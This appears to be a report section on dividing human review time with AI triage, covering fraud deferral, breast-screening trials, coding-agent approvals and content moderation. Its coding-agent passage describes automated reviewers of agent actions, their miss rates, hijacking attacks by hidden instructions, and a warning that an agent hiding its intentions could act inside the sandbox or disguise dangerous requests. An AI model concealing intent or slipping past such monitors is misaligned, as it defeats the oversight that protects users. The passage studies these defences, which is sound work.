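Designs based on the tool's uncertainty don't account for who will review the case. A person may do no better than the tool on cases where it is uncertain, and much better on some where it is confident. *Learning to defer* trains a system to estimate how likely the model and the person each are to be right. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) trace learning to defer to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018, and the simpler idea of a model that declines uncertain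 cases to 1970.

Suppose an analyst has time to review only one of two fraud cases. On the first, the model has a 55% chance of being right and the analyst has a 60% chance. On the second, the model has a 75% chance and the analyst has a 95% chance. Escalating by uncertainty sends the analyst the first case, which raises expected accuracy on that case by five percentage points, while learning to defer sends the second, where the gain is 20 points.

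With a team of analysts, the basic rule gives each case to whoever is most likely to be right, whether model or person. If one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, that analyst gets every case. Alves and colleagues designed DeCCaF to handle such limits. It has three parts:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that each case is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates the probability that each analyst would judge the case correctly. It can learn from past cases that only one analyst reviewed, whereas earlier methods generally assumed that every analyst had judged every case.
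3. An optimiser assigns a whole batch of cases at once, maximising the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's capacity.

To reflect unequal harms, both models give more weight in training to cases where a mistake is more costly.

The researchers tested DeCCaF with nine simulated analysts on alerts from a dataset of a million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones. It reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. In one scenario, a missed fraud was assigned a cost of 1 and a wrongly rejected application a cost of 0.057. The cost per 100 alerts was then 4.6 with the classifier alone, 4.0 with random assignment, 3.6 with an earlier deferral method and 3.4 with DeCCaF.

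DeCCaF did better than the alternatives in five of the six scenarios. In the other, it beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 runs. In that scenario, its model of the analysts was worse than chance at predicting which of their decisions would be right, so it had no sound basis for matching cases to people. The simulated analysts also followed fixed error formulas and never tired. The classifier always handled about a tenth of the alerts, so the experiment tested who should get each case, not how much human work the system could save.

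Systems like this can also make good analysts look bad by giving them the hardest cases. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone random cases, which would allow fair comparisons and provide new training data. Collecting enough human decisions to train such a system is expensive, although *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that good deferral methods can be trained with substantially fewer expert judgements.

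### Splitting a budget between tasks

An organisation may also have to divide review time between whole tasks before it knows how reliable the AI is at each. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies this problem for estimates such as the average answer to a survey question or the rate of faults in a customer service team's work. An AI predicts every answer, and people label only a sample so that analysts can correct the AI's errors.

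Let A be the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. With n human labels, the expected squared error of a task's estimate is A / n. If w is the task's importance and c the cost of a label, the next label is worth about w × A / (c × n²) per unit of cost. The best division makes this value equal across tasks, which means that:

n is proportional to √(w × A / c)

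This follows the same principle as the cut-off in a review queue, that no task should get a label that would be more useful on another task. Suppose two equally important tasks have A at 4 and 1, and the team can collect 300 labels. The rule gives them 200 and 100, for a total error of 4/200 + 1/100, or 0.030. An equal split gives 0.033. Giving the harder task four times as many labels as the other also gives 0.033, because each additional label on the same task helps less.

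A is unknown at the start, so Ye and colleagues' method estimates it as labels come in. It first collects three labels for every task and estimates A from the gap between human and AI answers. It then adds a bonus for tasks whose estimates are still uncertain, and buys the next label where the value per unit of cost looks highest. Without the bonus, a task that looked easy by chance might get too few labels to reveal the error.

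In a simulation with 100 tasks, the method matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On a real survey with 68 questions, it needed at most 4.5% fewer. The equal split was more accurate when the survey had fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question. This was mainly because the method treated yes-or-no questions as settled when the first few people happened to agree, and moved on too soon. The equal split also did better when the researchers made the questions similar in difficulty. It is therefore the better choice for a team that can collect only a few labels or has tasks of similar difficulty.

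The square-root rule is for measuring how well the AI does at each task. A team that wants to catch as many problems as possible should instead spend its time where the value per minute is highest, even if most of that time goes to one task.

### Approval requests from coding agents

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code traditionally stop to ask the user for approval before certain actions. Users nearly always approve. The approval rate for Claude Code was 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

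A high approval rate might simply mean that most actions are safe. Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission prompt replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it, and the rejection rate was even lower late in long sessions. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have taken less care than usual because they were not working on their own projects. But real users reject only 3% of permission prompts, compared with 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

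These testers' d in the value-per-minute rule is 0.136. Suppose an agent makes 720 requests, one of them dangerous, and the user takes ten seconds to answer each. The user spends two hours answering requests and has a 13.6% chance of stopping the dangerous one, which averages out to almost 15 hours per dangerous action caught.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's alternative, in which a second AI agent answers the requests. Codex runs inside a *sandbox*, which limits the files it can change and its access to the internet. Actions within those limits go ahead without review. For any other action, the reviewing agent considers the user's wishes, the security policy and the likely effects, then approves or denies it. After a denial, Codex has to find a safer method or ask the user.

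In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven it denied and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Asking the user about all 720 would have meant 720 interruptions instead of three. OpenAI puts the overall reduction in interruptions at roughly 200-fold.

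On synthetic tests, Auto-review's recall was 90.3% for actions that went dangerously beyond what the user wanted, 99.3% for three kinds of attack in which hidden instructions hijack the agent, and 96.1% on a third test of dangerous behaviour. Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests. This rate shows how rarely the tool blocks the agent, but not how many of the approved actions were harmful or how many of the denied ones were safe.

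Auto-review is a form of clearing without review and shares that design's weakness, since it doesn't check actions inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm there or make a dangerous request look harmless. To limit repeated attempts, the software stops the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. On the same page, OpenAI advises users who get too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox, for example by allowing one specific test command, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more.

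Claude Code's "auto mode" sorts actions into tiers by risk. Reading files and editing within the project need no check, because they change nothing or are easy to undo. An AI classifier checks riskier actions in two stages. The first stage, a fast filter, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones in a separate set. In the second stage, the same classifier re-examined the flagged actions, reasoning before it decided. This cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The dangerous set contained only 52 real actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

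In tests that Anthropic commissioned, all 720 hijacking attempts failed against each of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap came from the agents rather than their reviewers. With no reviewer, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

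Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when Claude makes high-stakes changes to production systems. The value-per-minute rule supports this advice if the person reads each action carefully. Someone who approves by habit, as most of the testers seem to have done, would stop fewer dangerous commands than the classifier.

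## What triage saved in breast screening

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on how much human time triage saves. In much of Europe, two people read every mammogram (*double reading*). The second reader catches few cancers that the first misses. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. If each reading takes a minute, finding one extra cancer takes about 38 hours of second reading, compared with two to three hours of staff time in Aberdeen's reviews of AI flags.

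When the two readers disagree, arbitration settles whether to call the woman back. Some British centres arbitrate only disagreements, while others arbitrate every proposed call-back. In Sweden, a radiologist can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. Arbitration takes much longer than an ordinary reading, so if a tool replaces second readings but causes more disagreements, the extra arbitration uses up some of the time saved.

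### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main results.

In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, but only on examinations that scored 8 or more, to limit distracting false marks. Radiologists could see the score from the start but first looked at the images without the marks. They had instructions to call back the women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false positive.

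Lång and colleagues analysed the first 80,000 women, and their figures for the AI group show how well the score separated the examinations.

| AI risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A second reading of the lowest-scoring examinations would therefore have found very few cancers, unless the first readers missed many. They may have missed some, since they knew the score was low and that no one else would check.

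Radiologists made 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (46,345 compared with 83,231). They found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, or 5.3 cancers per 1,000 readings compared with 2.4. Over the whole trial, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues report that readings fell by 44.2%. The saving depends on the programme and the design. De Vries and colleagues report that reading workload fell by 33.5% in Denmark's Capital Region, which already uses AI in routine screening.

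The MASAI totals include readings at consensus meetings. Subtracting the first and second readings leaves roughly 3,200 consensus readings in each group, so the AI did not shift work from ordinary reading to meetings.

### What happened to missed cancers

Fewer readings are a real saving only if readers don't miss more cancers as a result. The main outcome in MASAI was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one is due. For women who had reached their last scheduled screening, the researchers counted cancers diagnosed within two years. Readers may have overlooked an interval cancer, or it may have been invisible or absent at the time of the screening.

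The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, or about 82 and 93 cancers. The trial tested for *non-inferiority*, which means the researchers decided in advance how much worse a result they would tolerate, then checked whether they could rule out anything worse. They would accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the reduced workload, a ratio of 1.2. The observed ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

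AI-supported screening narrowly passed. The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, or about 0.3 extra per 1,000 women. It's good evidence against a large increase in missed cancers, but it doesn't show that AI reduced them.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which appeared between screenings. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of about 76, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Even if the AI group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would have been about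 78%.

Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm. In the analysis of the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 60 early, in situ cancers with AI and 38 without. Lång and colleagues worried that some of these were overdiagnoses. But radiologists also found more invasive cancers with AI, 184 compared with 165 without.

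MASAI tested triage, risk scores and marks together, so its results can't show how much each contributed. A programme that copied the triage but left out the marks could benefit less. All the readings also took place at one Swedish unit, where most of the radiologists were experienced.

### Readings and minutes

MASAI measured workload in readings, not time. Lång and colleagues estimated that the trial saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 readings an hour. This treats all readings as equally long, but the trial removed only second readings of lower-risk examinations, which are probably quicker than average.

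In PRAIM, the German study of software with a "safety net", the software also tagged 59% of the AI group's examinations as normal. Eisemann and colleagues measured a median reading time of 16 seconds for these, 30 seconds for examinations the AI left unclassified and 99 seconds for those that triggered the safety net.

If, as in MASAI, 920 of every 1,000 women get one reading and 80 get two, the number of readings before any consensus meeting falls by 46%, from 2,000 to 1,080. The 80 include a few women whose images the AI could not score. If the 80 examinations take twice as long to read as the others, reading time falls by 43%. If they take six times as long, about the ratio between PRAIM's longest and shortest medians, it falls by only 33%. A radiologist may also read more slowly when nobody else will check the examination, which would reduce the saving further.

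PRAIM cannot show how much time the AI saved, because the researchers could not time readings in the control group. A mammogram that the AI tags as normal may be quick to read because of the tag, or because there is nothing suspicious on it. The radiologists also chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest, so the timed readings included an unusually large share of easy ones.

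Without a comparison, it is even possible that AI slowed the radiologists down. The mean reading time was 39 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds for the others, or about 50 seconds overall in the AI group. In Norway, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) found a mean of 41 seconds without AI. The German radiologists were more than a fifth slower than that, but about 15% faster than the 59 seconds that de Vries and colleagues cite for an ordinary reading. Neither comparison is reliable, because the countries and timing methods differ. Hovda and colleagues, for example, left out readings longer than ten minutes as probable interruptions.

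Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. They estimated that workload would have fallen by 56.7%, the share of all examinations in the study with that tag. But these examinations were quicker to read, so based on the mean times above, skipping them would have saved only about 43% of reading time. It would also have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group. The estimated detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, although this depends on a statistical correction for the radiologists' choices.

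### More disagreements to settle

A simpler design gives the AI the second reader's job for every examination. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested this on past mammograms from 50,000 women at two centres in London. The researchers already knew which women had developed cancer within 39 months. In one arm, they used the original decisions of both human readers. In the other, they kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with that of Google's AI system.

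Warren and colleagues had 22 experienced readers, working in pairs, arbitrate all 8,732 cases that needed it in the two arms. Earlier studies had mostly simulated what arbitrators would do with an AI's verdict. The readers saw the current images, any available images from the previous screening round, and the earlier readers' opinions. In the AI arm, they also saw boxes around the areas the AI had marked as suspicious. The first centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the second arbitrated every proposed call-back.

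| | Centre 1, two people | Centre 1, person and AI | Centre 2, two people | Centre 2, person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second readings by people | 46,038 | 23,019 | 45,166 | 22,583 |
| Arbitrations | 891 | 2,158 | 2,558 | 3,125 |

Human readings fell by half at both centres, but arbitrations rose by 142% at the first and 22% at the second. The AI performed almost identically at the two centres, so most of the difference came from the human readers. Readers at the second centre proposed more call-backs, knowing that a panel would check every one. That centre already arbitrated 11.3% of cases, compared with 3.9% at the first, and the AI's flags added less to the total.

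Warren and colleagues estimated that the AI saved 36% of reading time at the first centre, 44% at the second and 40% overall, assuming an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. These percentages are too high, because the total they are based on appears to leave out the arbitrations that two human readers would have needed anyway.

At the first centre, the AI saved 23,019 readings but caused 1,267 more arbitrations, equivalent to 6,335 readings. That leaves a net saving of 16,684 readings. Dividing this by the 46,038 readings in the two-person arm gives the published saving of 36%. But the two-person arm also had 891 arbitrations, equivalent to another 4,455 readings. Adding these to the 46,038 lowers the saving to 33%. The same correction gives 34% both for the second centre and overall.

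The AI also could not process 8.7% of the original examinations, for example because the woman had breast implants. These still need two human readers, and counting those readings lowers the overall saving to about 31%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) is a companion study of five screening services. It estimates a saving of 32%, counting arbitration in both arms and including the examinations that the AI could not process.

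### How long an arbitration takes

The assumption that an arbitration takes as long as five readings matters as much as the arithmetic. Kelly and colleagues based it on 132 seconds for an arbitration and 25 seconds for a single reading, both taken from Khoo and colleagues' film-era study of computer-aided detection.

The ratio appears higher in newer figures from Norway. Hovda and colleagues also put the average consensus discussion at 132 seconds, but two or sometimes three radiologists take part. With 2.5 people on average and 41 seconds for an ordinary reading, a discussion takes as much staff time as about eight readings. To avoid underestimating the work, they used longer times in their own calculations, allowing five minutes for a discussion and one minute for a reading, which raises the ratio to 12.5.

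The table applies each ratio to the two London centres. It includes arbitration in both arms and excludes examinations that the AI could not process.

| Readings equivalent to one arbitration | Time saved, centre 1 | Time saved, centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 34% |
| 8 | 24% | 27% |
| 12.5 | 13% | 20% |

Replacing the second reader saves time in every case, but the saving at the first centre could be anywhere from an eighth to a third. The hours saved also may not be usable for arbitration, because some British services let radiographers (staff who usually take the images) do ordinary readings but not arbitrations. There, the AI would free radiographers' time but give arbitrators more work.

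The saving can also shrink when the AI is used on new images. Kelly and colleagues ran the system in the background at 12 London sites in 2023 and 2024, using thresholds based on mammograms from about 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while first human readers wanted to call back 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had aimed to keep the AI's rate within two percentage points of the first reader's and arbitrations below 2.5 times the usual number. They raised the thresholds after about two weeks, and the AI then flagged 6.7% and 10%. Newer mammography machines and changes in the readers' habits may both have contributed to the excess.

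### Correct flags that arbitrators rejected

After arbitration, screening with AI was about as accurate as screening with two people. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. Sensitivity was much lower than in MASAI because Warren and colleagues counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months, including those found at the next screening round three years later.

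By counting these later cancers, they could test whether the AI could lead to earlier diagnoses. The next table shows the share of cancers for which at least one reader, human or AI, proposed a call-back, and the share for which arbitration upheld the call-back.

| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
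| At this screening | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Between screenings | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Before arbitration, the person and the AI together had flagged 44 of the 136 interval cancers, while two people had flagged 21. The AI alone had flagged about 27% of the 136. After arbitration, the totals fell to 12 and 8, which reduced the lead from 23 cancers to four.

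An evaluation that stopped before arbitration would have greatly overstated the benefit of AI. Kelly and colleagues estimated that replacing the second reader with AI would increase the number of cancers detected before arbitration by 18–20%. In the study with real arbitrators, the final detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 women with AI and 7.6 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

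In all, arbitrators rejected the AI's call-back for 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Some of these flags gave arbitrators little reason to call the woman back, because the AI had marked the wrong part of the breast. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the women. The AI had marked only the wrong places in 36 of them, only the cancer in 24, and the cancer along with other areas in 20. The remaining four had more than one cancer, and the AI had found one and missed another.

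Women whose flags were rejected also had more false marks, an average of 1.27 each compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Three-quarters of them had images from an earlier screening, compared with half of all the women arbitrated in the AI arm. The AI did not use earlier images, so an arbitrator who saw no change since the last screening had a reason to overrule it, as the senior readers in Aberdeen often did. The software also showed only boxes, with no indication of confidence or the type of abnormality.

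Most of the AI's flags deserved rejection, however. Among the women who went to arbitration, it flagged 3,124 who did not have cancer, and the arbitrators overruled it for 2,307 of them. They rejected about 25 wrong flags for every correct one. Calling back all 2,400 women whose flags they rejected would have taken about 26 hours of radiologist time per cancer, using Hovda and colleagues' allowance of one hour for each woman's further tests. Among the women whom arbitrators did call back in the AI arm, one in five had cancer, which works out to about five hours per cancer. Even 26 hours might be worthwhile for a dangerous cancer, but the tests would not have found all 93 cancers, since some were probably too small or had not yet developed.

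A better aim is to help arbitrators tell the 93 from the 2,307. Warren and colleagues suggest using earlier images, reducing false marks, and showing the type of abnormality and the AI's confidence in each mark. They also say that women might skip arbitration and go straight to further tests when the AI is very confident. MASAI's instruction to call back the top 1% was close to this, although a radiologist still made the decision. Among the first 80,000 women, 490 examinations were in that group. Radiologists called back 189 of these women, and 136 of them had cancer. This may be one reason AI increased detection in MASAI but not in London, though the studies also used different software and readers.

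### A small part of a radiologist's job

Even a large saving in reading time may free little of a radiologist's week. Hovda and colleagues collected staffing figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway, which together had 70.7 full-time radiologist positions in 2024. Two radiologists read each of about 247,000 screening examinations. At one minute per reading, that took 6.5 person-years, or 9% of the radiologists' working time. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would free half of that, 3.3 person-years or about 4.5% of their working time. The rest of the job includes examining women with symptoms and carrying out further tests.

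The one-minute figure is high. At the measured mean of 41 seconds, reading takes about 6% of working time and the AI would free about 3%. But some of the 70.7 positions were vacant, so reading may take up a larger share of the hours radiologists actually work. The share also ranged from 5% to 21% across centres.

Extra consensus meetings could cancel the saving. These meetings already took 2.9 person-years. In Norway, every examination that either reader finds at all suspicious goes to a consensus meeting, much as at the second London centre, where AI increased arbitrations by 22%. The same increase in Norway would take another 0.6 person-years and leave a saving of about 2.6. If meetings rose by 142%, as arbitrations did at the first London centre, the extra meetings would take more time than the AI had freed.

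Call-backs matter even more, because each one takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. Norwegian centres called back 3.2% of women in 2024. Hovda and colleagues calculated that a rise to 5.5% would add 4.6 person-years of work, more than the 3.3 saved by replacing a reader. By the same arithmetic, that saving would disappear at a call-back rate of about 4.8%. A fall to 2.0% would free 2.3 person-years. A rise to 5.5% looks unlikely with a well-set threshold, because MASAI's call-back rate rose only from 2.0% to 2.2% and the rate in the London study fell slightly.

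Hovda and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of AI in screening may be finding more cancers rather than saving radiologists' time. Their calculation left out the money and staff time needed for licences, computer systems and local testing.

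## Content moderation queues, where delay matters

A harmful post gathers views while it waits for review, so removing it does less good the longer the review takes. A moderation team therefore has to measure how soon its reviewers catch each problem, as well as how many they catch. An extra day's delay matters less in reading a mammogram, which will usually show the same cancer.

### How a post reaches a reviewer

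*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes Facebook's review system. A review task, or "job", begins when a user reports something or a classifier flags it. The system may split a reported page into its individual posts, so one report can create many jobs. Two reports of the same post can also create two jobs. The software sorts jobs into queues by language, region and suspected violation, and offers each job only to reviewers with the right skills. A review takes from a few seconds to many minutes.

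Meta's software decides the clear cases and ranks the rest for human review by severity, spread and likelihood of violation. Before this ranking, reviewers spent most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of which, Meta says, broke no rule or did little harm. According to *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022), about 15,000 people were reviewing more than two million pieces of content a day by the end of 2021, which works out to about 130 each.

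In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would require much higher confidence from its filters before they removed a post. For less serious violations, Meta would wait for a user report. Zuckerberg called this a tradeoff and said "we're going to catch less bad stuff". SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Meta would also more often require several reviewers to agree before removing a post, which takes more reviewer time per decision.

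Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years. *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI*, from San Jose Inside, quotes the company as saying that AI will take on repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as scams, where offenders keep changing tactics, while people will keep the most complex and consequential decisions. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, from heise online, summarises a Financial Times report that large language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review. The newspaper's sources expected the models to handle nine in ten tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. As with mammogram readings, halving the number of requests does not necessarily halve the work, because the AI may be taking over the quickest ones.

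### Harmful views prevented per reviewer-hour

Suppose two posts each have a 50% chance of breaking the same rule, and each takes three minutes to review. Post A will get 5,000 views an hour for two hours and then none. Post B will get 100 views an hour for 200 hours. A reviewer can look at one now and the other in an hour.

| | Views left on A at review | Views left on B at review | Expected harmful views prevented |
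|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 10,000 | 19,900 | 14,950 |
| B first | 5,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |

Recall at a fixed budget is the same for both orders, because the reviewer examines both posts either way. A score that reflects delay is:

harmful views prevented per reviewer-hour = Σ (p × d × v) / hours of review

This is the value-per-minute rule with harm measured in views. As before, p is the chance of a problem and d is the chance that the reviewer catches it. The number of views the post would still get after the decision is v, which shrinks while the post waits, so the value of reviewing it falls too. If the reviewer always recognises a violation, reviewing A first prevents 149,500 harmful views per hour of review, compared with 125,000 for reviewing B first.

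Post B has twice as many views to come, but an hour's delay uses up only 100 of them, compared with 5,000 for A. If the reviewer will get to both posts, the better order therefore depends on how fast each post's remaining views run out. If there is time for only one, the reviewer should choose B, because reviewing it prevents 10,000 harmful views on average instead of 5,000.

Measures that count posts don't capture the effects of delay. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) scores a moderation system by the combined accuracy of the model and its moderators when people can review only a fixed share of posts. If a model is 90% accurate, and moderators review 5% of posts and correct mistakes in 40% of those, combined accuracy rises to 92%, even if every correction comes a week late.

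Platforms also report *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to violating content. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) argues for this measure because it includes harmful posts that nobody detects or reports, as well as those removed too late. The number of harmful views prevented per reviewer-hour leaves out the undetected posts.

However, prevalence is a poor measure of the reviewers' own contribution. Suppose a platform has a billion views in a month, two million of them on violating posts, and its reviewers prevent another 500,000 in 1,000 hours of work. Prevalence is 0.2%, and the reviewers prevent 500 harmful views an hour. The next month, twice as many people post violating content. The reviewers prevent a million harmful views in the same number of hours, but four million get through. Prevalence has doubled even though the reviewers prevented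 twice as many harmful views per hour.

### Why waits rise so steeply

How long a post waits depends heavily on how busy the reviewers are. In the simplest model of a queue, posts arrive at random, one reviewer takes them in order, and review times vary randomly around an average. The average wait before a review starts is:

average wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is *utilisation*, the share of the reviewer's time that the work takes up. With three-minute reviews, the waits are:

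| Posts per hour | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 19.8 | 99% | almost 5 hours |

A reviewer can clear a backlog only in time not taken up by new posts. If a burst of posts adds 30 minutes of work, a reviewer with 10% of their time to spare needs about five hours to catch up. With 5% to spare, it takes ten hours, and another burst may well arrive before then.

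When 18 posts arrive an hour, one more false flag an hour takes three minutes to dismiss but adds 30 minutes to the average wait. In total, the posts that arrive in an hour wait about ten hours longer. A post like A would get 2,500 more views in those 30 minutes. Moving urgent posts to the front of the queue avoids most of this delay for them, but false flags that look equally urgent still delay them.

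A large team has shorter waits than a single reviewer at the same utilisation, because somebody is more likely to be free, but its waits also climb steeply near 100%. Makhijani and colleagues simulated a plan to give reviewers in Texas an extra queue. In the simulation, the reviewers' workload rose by only 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 of the 1,660 hours available, but the average time from a job's arrival to the decision rose from about 3 minutes to 22.

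When work arrives faster than reviewers can handle it, the queue keeps growing until the team drops some jobs or adds staff. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models an AI system whose reliability drifts and whose doubtful cases go to human experts. In the model, once workload and drift together pass a certain point, no policy can maintain the safety standard without letting the queue grow endlessly.

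### Urgent scans in radiology

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration have applied queueing theory to software that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's list. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, consider a radiologist who takes an average of ten minutes per scan and interrupts other readings when the software flags one. In their main example, 10% of scans show the disease, and the software flags 95% of those and 11% of the rest. Their model implies these average waits, in minutes:

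| Radiologist's utilisation | Any scan, no software | Flagged scan | Unflagged scan | Scan with disease, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 40 | 1.8 | 49 | 4.2 |
| 95% | 190 | 2.3 | 235 | 14 |

The software therefore saves patients with the disease about three minutes at 30% utilisation and 36 minutes at 80%. Thompson and colleagues report savings of about two minutes and about an hour. The second figure seems too high, since the average wait without the software is only 40 minutes, but the savings do rise steeply with utilisation.

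The software adds no reading capacity, so patients whose scans it doesn't flag wait longer. It misses 5% of patients with the disease, and they wait 49 minutes instead of 40 when the radiologist is 80% busy. False flags do less damage here than in moderation, because the radiologist has to read every scan anyway. A false flag on a scan only changes the reading order, whereas one on a post that nobody would otherwise have reviewed also adds work. If the software flagged 33% of healthy scans instead of 11%, the average wait for a scan with the disease would rise from about four minutes to between seven and eight.

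In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) checked this kind of model against records from a large academic hospital. The hospital had introduced software that looked for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on chest scans. After that, the average time from scan to first report for patients with a clot fell from 68.9 minutes to 46.7 during working hours. At nights, weekends and holidays it fell only from 44.8 to 42.0, which could easily be chance.

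The model predicted savings of 29.6 minutes in working hours and 2.1 minutes at other times, close to the observed 22.2 and 2.8. The study's arrival and reading times imply that three radiologists would be busy about 95% of the time in working hours and 64% outside them. A fourth radiologist would have cut the working-hours figure to 71% and the predicted saving to almost zero. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether such software saves time.

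The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the records did not show how many radiologists were available. Staff said there were usually three or four, and the predictions that matched assumed three. The researchers also had to exclude about a third of the scans because they were recorded as completed after their reports. The study compared two periods, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed to the improvement.

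### Ranking posts from many risk models

Meta uses many separate models to score posts for dozens of kinds of violation. A score of 0.8 from a nudity model may mean something quite different from 0.8 from a hate speech model, so Meta can't rank posts by raw score alone. Avadhanula and colleagues describe the system Meta deployed to solve this problem. It uses a *bandit* algorithm, which learns which choices give good results by trying them, and gets a result only for the choices it makes. Here a choice is a post to review, and the result is the severity of any violation the reviewer finds.

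The algorithm divides each model's scores into ranges and uses reviewers' decisions to learn how severe the posts in each range tend to be. It adds a bonus to scores in ranges with few decisions, so that reviewers see enough of those posts to test the model. Each post's predicted severity is the highest of its adjusted scores. The algorithm updates the adjustments every five minutes and gives older decisions less weight. This lets Meta add simple new models quickly. After the 2021 European football final, for example, it added one that looked for emojis people were using in racist comments about Black players, and the algorithm learned how reliable that model's scores were.

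Meta measures the value of a review by what it calls *integrity value*:

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks a post according to how fast its integrity value is changing. In the earlier example, it would pick post A first.

In a test in August 2021, reviewers handled 963,908 jobs chosen by the bandit and 1,184,526 chosen by Meta's previous system, which used a single model for all violations. With the same reviewer capacity, the bandit raised total integrity value by 13%, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.9% to 25.2%. To match the 13% gain, the previous system would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer-hours a year, or roughly 400 full-time reviewers. Integrity value relies on predicted views, so the test did not directly measure how many harmful views the bandit prevented.

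Testing a new ranking on live queues is difficult because many reviewers work on several queues, so a change to one affects the others. Makhijani and colleagues built QUEST to simulate such changes before they go live. It replays past jobs with their real review times and view counts, along with reviewers' schedules and skills.

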